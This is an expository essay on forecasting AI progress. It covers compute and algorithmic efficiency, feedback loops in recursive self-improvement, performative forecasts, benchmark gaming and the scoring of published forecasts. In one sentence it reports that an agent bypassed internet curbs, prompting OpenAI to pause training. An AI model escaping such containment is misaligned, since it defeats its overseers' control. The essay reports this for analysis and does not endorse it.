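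The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those two figures imply that the saving grows as compute to the power 0.42. If training compute rises 4.1-fold a year, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable AI systems, measured algorithmic efficiency would rise 1.8-fold a year even if nobody invented anything new.

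Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude.

If known algorithms yield larger gains in larger training runs, a compute slowdown would also slow measured algorithmic progress. The model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predicts the same effect for a different reason, which is that researchers find new algorithms through larger experiments. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is evidence against a purely compute-driven explanation. Better training data explain that rise more easily.

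### Can research labour replace compute?

If compute growth slows, progress could continue at close to its old rate if more researchers, human or automated, can make up for the missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

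*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, research combines labour with raw compute. Its alternative model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest systems. Each of these experiments needs more compute as those systems grow.

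The baseline gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. The alternative gave −0.10, which means that labour can hardly replace experiments at all. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two estimates is about four times the largest reported standard error.

This is a measured case of structural error. Changing the form of the model reverses the conclusion drawn from the same data, and neither standard error reflects this.

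The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute stays fixed, and automated researchers increase research labour tenfold. Under the formula that Whitfill and Wu use, effective research effort rises by a factor of

[ ½ + ½ × 10^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| σ | Gain from ten times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline) | 4.6× | None |
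| 0.89 (baseline with different compute prices) | 2.9× | About 325× |
| 0 (close to the alternative) | None | None possible |

The middle row comes from one of the robustness checks. Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently moved the baseline estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is a change from substitutes to complements. This matters less than it sounds for a forecast of a few years, because a limit of 325× is too distant to constrain research soon, whereas a σ near zero would constrain it immediately.

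The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the ratio of research to training compute, and therefore the number of frontier experiments, which is the key input in the alternative model. Since that model also controls for training compute, its estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

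Theoretical work has not settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four separate possible bottlenecks: human labour, experimental compute, training compute and inference compute (used to run AI systems). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future research.

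### What would tell the causes apart

A slowdown in compute growth would provide some of the independent variation that the data lack. In the two-input example, if compute growth halved, the predictions of the compute-only and research-only explanations would differ by 1.55 doublings after a year, five times the typical scatter around the five-system line. The difference would take more than a year to observe, because a developer needs time to turn compute into a finished system. The evidence would also be weaker if a fall in investment slowed both compute growth and hiring, which Whitfill and colleagues consider plausible.

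A pause in training at one developer would be informative if its researchers kept working and the pause were long enough. At 3.1 doublings a year, two weeks of progress is only 0.12 doublings, well within the scatter. A pause of about ten weeks would reduce growth by 0.6 doublings if progress stopped completely. The forecaster would also need to know whether the developer had used the idle compute for experiments.

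Ablation experiments can separate the effects of algorithms and compute without waiting for a slowdown, and Epoch AI argues for running them at larger scales. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* suggests studying systems that used unusual amounts of compute for their year, but warns that techniques designed for large systems often work worse than older ones at small scale. Small-scale tests of modern methods could therefore make compute look more important than it is.

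Comparing developers would help separate the effects of compute and algorithms if some developers had much more compute than others but used similar algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares developers but has too few observations to estimate how each company's advantage changes over time. Such comparisons also have selection bias if developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

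Whitfill proposes assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an instrument, something that changes a developer's compute without affecting the quality of its algorithms, as a delayed power connection at a data centre might. An instrument can remove the bias caused by developers' choices, but it doesn't show which form of model is right. Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument for the relative price of labour, and their two models still gave different estimates, 2.77 and 0.13.

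Planned randomised trials would measure σ directly. A trial could limit some research teams to small experiments, give others enough compute for large ones, and then test both groups' improvements at full scale. If the small-experiment teams' improvements held up as well as the others', frontier-scale experiments would be less of a bottleneck than the alternative model implies.

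## Forecasting a social and economic process

Companies and investors decide how much compute and research effort to buy based partly on how capable the latest AI systems are and partly on the forecasts they have read. Most engineering methods for estimating model error leave out responses to forecasts, because an object such as an aircraft wing doesn't respond to predictions about itself.

### When capability pays for compute

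A more capable AI system earns more revenue and attracts more investment. Its developer spends the money on compute, which makes the next system more capable. Engineers call estimation under these conditions closed-loop identification, because the output feeds back into the input. This feedback can make estimates misleading. In a house with a thermostat, for example, the heater runs most when the weather is coldest, so someone who compares heater power with indoor temperature could conclude that heating cools the house.

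Let y be capability and u compute, both on logarithmic scales and measured from their averages:

y = b × u + e

u = k × y + w

The forecaster wants b, the effect of compute on capability. The number k is how strongly developers raise compute when capability rises, e stands for other causes of capability such as better algorithms, and w is any change in funding unrelated to capability. A better algorithm raises capability and, through k, compute as well. An ordinary regression of y on u then credits compute with some of the algorithm's effect. If e and w are independent, the slope in a very large sample is

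[ b × var(w) + k × var(e) ] / [ var(w) + k² × var(e) ]

Suppose b is 0.5, k is 0.8, and e and w have equal variance. The regression estimates b as 0.79, which is 59% too high. More data only narrows the confidence interval around 0.79. If w never varies, the estimate is 1/k, or 1.25, which reflects the developers' spending habits and gives no information about b.

Developers need time to buy compute, so today's spending responds to past capability. This delay would remove the bias if each year's e were unrelated to the last. But much of the bias probably remains, because good algorithms stay in use for years and investors also spend in anticipation of the next system.

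The bias does little harm to a plain trend forecast as long as the loop keeps working as before. It matters when a forecaster estimates the effect of a compute shortfall. In the example, a shortfall of one unit lowers capability by 0.5, but the forecaster expects it to fall by 0.79.

Where an engineer would add a known test signal to the input, forecasters need an instrument, such as the delayed power connection mentioned earlier. Without one, they can at least try a range of values for k. If the variances are equal and k is between 0 and 0.8, an estimated slope of 0.79 is compatible with a b between 0.48 and 0.79.

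### How strong is the research loop?

AI systems also do part of the research used to build their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues describe each link in this process by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. If the loops together are strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when human labour and training compute stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

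For the research loop, their condition can be written as

loop gain = (return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points on Epoch's published index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The loop gain therefore exceeds 1 if one more index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

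Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers in early 2025 was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which implies a loop gain of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

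This is a rough calculation, and plausible changes to its inputs move the answer across the threshold:

| Change to the inputs | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Productivity only doubled | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

Doubled productivity is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research. The third row matters because the condition depends on the value of the next point, and 9% is an average since early 2025. Tenfold algorithmic progress is Epoch AI's central guess, but it would make the index rise almost eight points a year faster if the 6.5 stayed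 the same. A forecaster who accepts the faster rate should therefore probably lower the 6.5 too.

The calculation leaves out the loop through revenue and compute, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. Including the economic loops would require five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how capability affects output. AI companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the strength of the revenue loop depends on what investors expect.

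Even a loop gain above 1 might not last. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's compute to zero would halve the total, and further progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A forecaster who fits a trend during one will overestimate later progress.

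### Why errors grow near the threshold

Suppose some outside event adds one unit of progress. With a loop gain of g, that unit produces g more in the next round of development, then g², and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

| Loop gain g | Total after five rounds of feedback | Eventual total | Eventual total if g is really 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4 |
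| 0.8 | 3.7 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 10 | 20 |

An error of 0.05 in g has little effect on the eventual total when g is 0.56, but can double it when g is 0.9. The error in the total is also asymmetric, so if g is 0.8, give or take 0.1, the total is between 3.3 and 10, with a central value of 5. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a symmetric interval around a central forecast makes no sense.

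The differences take time to appear. After five rounds, the totals for loop gains of 0.7 and 0.9 differ by a factor of 1.6, and they eventually differ by a factor of 3. A model with the wrong loop gain can therefore fit data from several generations of AI systems well.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies this problem with a model that includes the delay between an improvement and its return as faster research. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if

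R = χ × a / σ > 1

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. R plays the same role as the loop gain above. It doesn't depend on the overall pace of research, so a large budget can produce fast progress while R is below 1.

It is hard to see when R passes 1 because theRate at which a small improvement's effect grows rises smoothly from zero at that point. That rate can't exceed ln(R) divided by the delay, however fast the research is. With a six-month delay and an R of 1.2, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. With an R of 1.05, it takes at least seven years. Burtsev concludes that we can't tell from the slope of a benchmark trend which side of the threshold the industry is on.

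Data from one company are not enough either. If two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's, the pair's R is 1.1. Burtsev also shows that R can fall back below 1 as research becomes harder. These results describe a model, and nobody has measured a or σ well enough to estimate the industry's R.

Better measurements would improve forecasts more than longer trend lines would. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how much of their research money they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers to estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until such data exist, a forecaster can give separate projections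 for several values of the loop gain and estimate the probability that it exceeds 1.

### When companies and governments change the rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that any change in policy will systematically alter the equations of an econometric model. Those equations consist of people's best decision rules, which change systematically when the conditions people face change. Lucas thought this problem, now called the Lucas critique, only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts but was fundamental when someone used a model to compare policies.

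The two equations for compute and capability illustrate this. Suppose a new safety policy makes developers more cautious about scaling up, so that k falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The effect of compute on capability is still 0.5, but the regression slope falls from 0.79 to 0.67. A forecaster who had estimated the old slope perfectly would now have the wrong one. The best remedy is to model the decision rule and the technology separately, so that a policy can change one without changing the other.

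A structural break is a lasting change in a forecasting model's parameters, whatever its cause. Several events in 2026 could turn out to be breaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

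A one-time pause shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. If companies need longer safety checks for each more capable system, the slope falls. Forecasters can't tell from the pauses alone which will happen. When a company shelves a release, capability may also keep growing inside the company while public measurements stand still. At the 2025 rate of one doubling every 118 days, a six-month delay in releases would leave the best public time horizon about 1.5 doublings lower than it would be without the delay.

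Power, chips and local politics can also cause breaks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Whether this slows the industry depends on how easily developers can build elsewhere. If compute growth does slow, the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predicts that growth in time horizons will slow proportionally.

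Ordinary intervals leave out such breaks, but a forecaster can add them. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the growth rate permanently halves from 3.1 doublings a year. Over the 2.1 years from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2027, the chance of such a break is 37%. A break halfway through would lower the final horizon by 1.6 doublings, as much as the distance from the central estimate to the lower end of the interval from the six-system fit. The 20% is a judgement, because the record contains only one apparent break, in 2024, which is almost no evidence of how often breaks occur.

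Forecasters would also notice the break late. If growth halved, a typical system would take about five months to fall two residual standard deviations below the old trend line. Watching compute orders, power connections and company policies helps, because these can change before the capability data do.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds progress up. It may also alarm a government into slowing progress down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their framework describes the outcomes that follow when someone uses a model with parameters θ by a probability distribution D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest expected error on the outcomes that its own use produces:

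θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Refitting a stable model to the new outcomes gives the same model again.

As an illustration, suppose AI capability would grow by 2 doublings a year if investors expected no growth, and each doubling a year in a published forecast F changes actual growth by r:

actual growth = 2 + r × F

The forecast is stable when it equals actual growth, at F = 2/(1 − r). This stable value is 2.9 doublings a year if r is 0.3, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling, and 1.5 if r is −0.3, which makes it partly self-defeating. In both cases, a forecaster who starts at 2 and always publishes the latest outcome as the next forecast gets close to the stable value within a few rounds. If r were −1.2, the forecasts would swing more widely each time and never settle.

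Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that refitting converges if the error measure is well-behaved and small changes in the model have a limited effect on outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of methods that learn from one outcome at a time. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same distribution of outcomes whenever it is used. Investors in 2026 probably respond differently to a growth forecast than they did in 2023, and a forecaster can refit only a few times before the response changes again.

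A forecast can influence the outcome it predicts and still be calibrated. Grunberg and Modigliani proved this in 1954, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). The 2025 paper shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, but warns that they are not always desirable. For example, a forecast that sets off a race between AI developers could be accurate and leave everyone worse off.

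A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable forecast stays the same however strongly people react to it, while another forecast has a much smaller expected error.

Accuracy is also weaker evidence for a model when people react to its forecasts. In the example with r at 0.3, a forecast of 2.9 comes true, but a forecast of 2 would have led to growth of 2.6. A good hindcast therefore doesn't prove that progress would have been the same without the forecast. Developers who publish forecasts have even more influence on the outcome, since they can work to make those forecasts come true. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review of the field, notes that firms can use predictions to pursue their own objectives.

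The size of r is unknown for AI. There is good evidence that METR's time-horizon chart has influenced public discussion and other forecasts. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the chart as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly, and the AI Futures Project built forecasts on it. The evidence for an effect on investment is much weaker. *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion, based on anecdotes, that the chart has influenced major investment decisions, but disclaims any knowledge of what happens in boardrooms. Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts drive funding and attract talent. This is plausible, but the example they document is the chip industry.

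Measuring r is hard because forecasts and investment both respond to the same news about AI systems. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the use of a prediction as an intervention with its own causal effect. To isolate that effect, a researcher needs forecasts to change for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as the correction of a mistake. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, though the AI systems had not changed. Researchers could check whether investors or officials responded, although a change this small might have no visible effect. Meanwhile, forecasters can state what reaction they assume and keep a dated record of what they published.

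### Training towards the test

Developers can also react to the measure. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performativity as just another name for this law. A forecast that attracts investment may raise capability itself, while training for a particular test can raise the score much more than capability.

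*How to game the METR plot* argues that the time-horizon chart was easy to influence in 2025. The best horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and most of those in this range involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, so a developer could buy or generate training data on the same topics. The author doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve their position on the chart, since developers have commercial reasons to train AI systems in these areas. Such training would still make the chart overstate progress on other kinds of work.

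The range from one to four hours covers two doublings, with about seven tasks in each. As a rough calculation, if each extra task solved moves the horizon past one more task, three extra successes would lengthen the horizon by 0.43 doublings, or 35%. On the 2025 trend, that equals 51 days of progress.

The post also claimed that METR's logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many other curves give the same trend, which the employee attributed to task lengths being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and AI systems' raw scores improving at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter re-estimated the horizons without assuming a logistic curve and found wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author then largely withdrew the claim about the curve, but maintained that the overlap between METR's topics and developers'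 priorities was the bigger risk. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper disagreed with parts of the post but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was a major weakness.

Witkin, who could identify 35 HCAST task families in the original suite, adds that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions. Contamination was therefore possible, but these counts don't show how much it raised the scores. In METR's later test, described above, removing public tasks made little difference to most systems other than Claude Opus 4.6.

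Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to the LM Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Pimpale and colleagues used ratings from the same leaderboard in their forecasts.

In February 2026 OpenAI called on developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading AI systems had seen some of the problems during training. It also audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, below the 87% in Pimpale and colleagues'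 high forecast. Training exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a forecaster can't assume that all the errors bias scores in the same direction.

Targeted training distorts the growth rate only if the boost it gives to scores grows over time. Forecasters can check for this by tracking the gap between scores on public tasks and on comparable private ones. If the gap widens by 0.2 doublings a year, they can subtract that from the growth rate and include the correction's uncertainty in the forecast interval. The private tasks have to cover work that developers don't specifically train for, because developers can train on the same topics without seeing the tasks themselves.

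### One industry, one history

There is only one AI industry to learn from. Its companies are not independent repetitions, since they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If n companies' errors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide as much information about the average error as

n / [ 1 + (n − 1) × ρ ]

independent companies. Five companies with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2. METR's record has a similar limit over time. From 2019 to 2025 it has room for only three separate two-year forecasts, however many overlapping ones a forecaster makes.

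Defenders of trend forecasts reply that totals can be regular even when individual events are not. The effects of many small inventions partly average out, and companies work harder when they fall behind. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted for decades through many changes in technology. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute of notable AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues the same for time horizons, citing the six-year trend and similar trends on other data. Another commenter answers that the industry has changed too much in the last few years for the older data to be a good guide.

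Moore's law held steady partly because companies coordinated around it and kept funding the research it required, so it supports a forecast for AI only if someone does the same for AI. Sarma and colleagues report that Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as a baseline for its technology plans, and the industry had to keep increasing its research effort to maintain the pace.

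The time-horizon data provide a more direct test. Time horizons doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that trend in February 2025 would have predicted 1.6 doublings by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The actual increase was 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Measurement error could explain part of the difference, but if both rates are right, forecasts based on them would differ by 3.4 doublings after three years. Growth in both periods was close enough to exponential to make a trend line a sensible starting point, but the rate varied too much to justify a narrow forecast interval several years ahead.

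## How published forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts published before the outcome are a harder test of a method than hindcasts, which use outcomes the tester already knows, because nobody can adjust the method afterwards. For AI, such forecasts now cover benchmark scores, company revenue and whole scenarios, although few have reached their target dates.

### Scoring a public forecast

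Reviewers can score a forecast only if its wording stays fixed and a resolution rule states in advance which measurement will decide the outcome. These conditions are hard to meet. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest jointly reviewed a survey of forecasts of AI progress in 2025. One question concerned OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so the question had no answer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents started from a score that OpenAI had measured, but Epoch's tests decided the outcome. For the same AI system, o3, OpenAI's figure was about 25% and Epoch's was 18.7%. A July update also altered most of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark.

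For interval forecasts, the simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. On its own it is easy to game. A forecaster can reach 90% coverage by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. A proper score removes the incentive to do this, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One proper score for intervals is

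score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

where α is the stated chance of a miss and the distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40. Moving the upper limit out by a small amount adds that amount to the width for certain, and saves 40 times as much if the outcome lies above the limit. The cost and the expected saving balance when the chance of an outcome above the limit is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is where the upper limit of a 95% interval belongs.

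Take the line through the five time horizons that METR had published by December 2025. It gave an interval of 215 to 814 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR first reported 870. The interval is 1.92 doublings wide and the outcome lies 0.096 doublings above it, so the score is

1.92 + 40 × 0.096 = 5.8

An interval twice as wide around the same centre would have contained the outcome and scored 3.8.

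### How little ten outcomes prove

If outcomes are independent, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. A forecaster whose intervals do contain it 90% of the time has a 93% chance. A score of at least eight out of ten is therefore only 2.4 times as likely from the accurate forecaster as from the overconfident one. Over 50 outcomes, the overconfident forecaster would have only an 8% chance of getting 40 or more right.

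AI benchmark outcomes are correlated because a few AI systems set the records on most benchmarks, and a better training method can raise all the scores together. Ten outcomes with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 contain as much information about a forecaster's average error as 1.8 independent ones. Surveying more forecasters doesn't solve this, because one surprise can make most of them wrong at once.

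### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest recruited 421 respondents for its survey, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they probably expected faster progress than most researchers did. Some also gave 80% intervals. The table shows Epoch AI's results, with starting scores that include o3.

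| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
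| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

About 78% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But there were only seven outcomes, so a change in one or two of them could have made the figure quite different. Epoch revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing the review, and the 78% figure may still use the older value.

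The close match on RE-Bench is partly luck. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's announcement of o3 moved the median forecast from about 30% below the outcome to about 10% above it.

Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 percentage points. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, which would attract scrutiny.

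On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents' forecast was seven points too high. They had good reasons to expect rapid progress, because coding suits reasoning systems, developers train hard for this benchmark, and scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly once they started to improve. Epoch's reviewer agreed with these arguments and was slightly puzzled that the score stayed near 81%. On the logistic scale, which corrects for the ceiling at 100%, the seven-point miss is about as large as the 13-point miss on OSWorld.

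Faulty tests are one possible explanation. The reviewer doubted it because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10% and AI systems had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark, which makes the explanation more plausible. If it is correct, forecasters misjudged the benchmark as well as the AI systems.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, or 0.93 doublings. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. If respondents treated $4.7 billion as the year-end figure, the outdated start accounts for 0.45 doublings of the miss, and grading only the final figure would wrongly attribute that part to the growth forecast. The other 0.48 came from underestimating growth, since the median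 forecast implied a 3.4-fold rise and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also had yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these three forecasts is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

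Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better. The results are no evidence of skill, but three related decisions by one company are too small a sample to show that the respondents lacked it.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Forecasters did much worse on AI three years earlier. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities participants had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

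| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the four outcomes were independent, and general progress in language models drove all of them. If they count as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

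Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. These results give some support for using a trend as a baseline, but that support is weaker for AI than it appears, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

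Forecasters' short-term accuracy was also barely related to their longer-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. A good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI.

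### Grading the pace of AI 2027

A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a single path without prediction intervals, so reviewers can't check how often outcomes fell within them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, instead compared the pace of actual progress with the pace it had predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

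A pace of 1 means progress matches the forecast, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. One simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the actual change by the predicted change. *AI 2027* predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The rise was 2.5 points instead of 13, a pace of 0.19. Another way is to divide the predicted time to reach a level by the actual time. The scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, six months after publication. If it first reached that level in October, the pace was 0.33.

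The average pace of progress, relative to the predictions, depends on how the predictions are grouped. The 58–66% estimate was calculated by averaging within categories and then across them, so that compute, which was mostly on schedule and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Grouping by category is reasonable, but it affects the projected dates. The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace it would end after 51 months, in mid-2029, and at 84% after 39 months, in mid-2028.

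The grade for a time horizon forecast can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve published in April 2025, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a central path from the corrected model, the pace was 1.04. The first figure is appropriate for grading the forecast as published, and the second is more relevant to deciding whether to trust the corrected model.

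The project later raised its overall estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. It had also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly. The increase may therefore partly reflect the dropped predictions rather than faster progress.

Progress slower than the scenario is also weak evidence that its authors were too aggressive. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Even if that median was well calibrated, progress had about an even chance of being slower.

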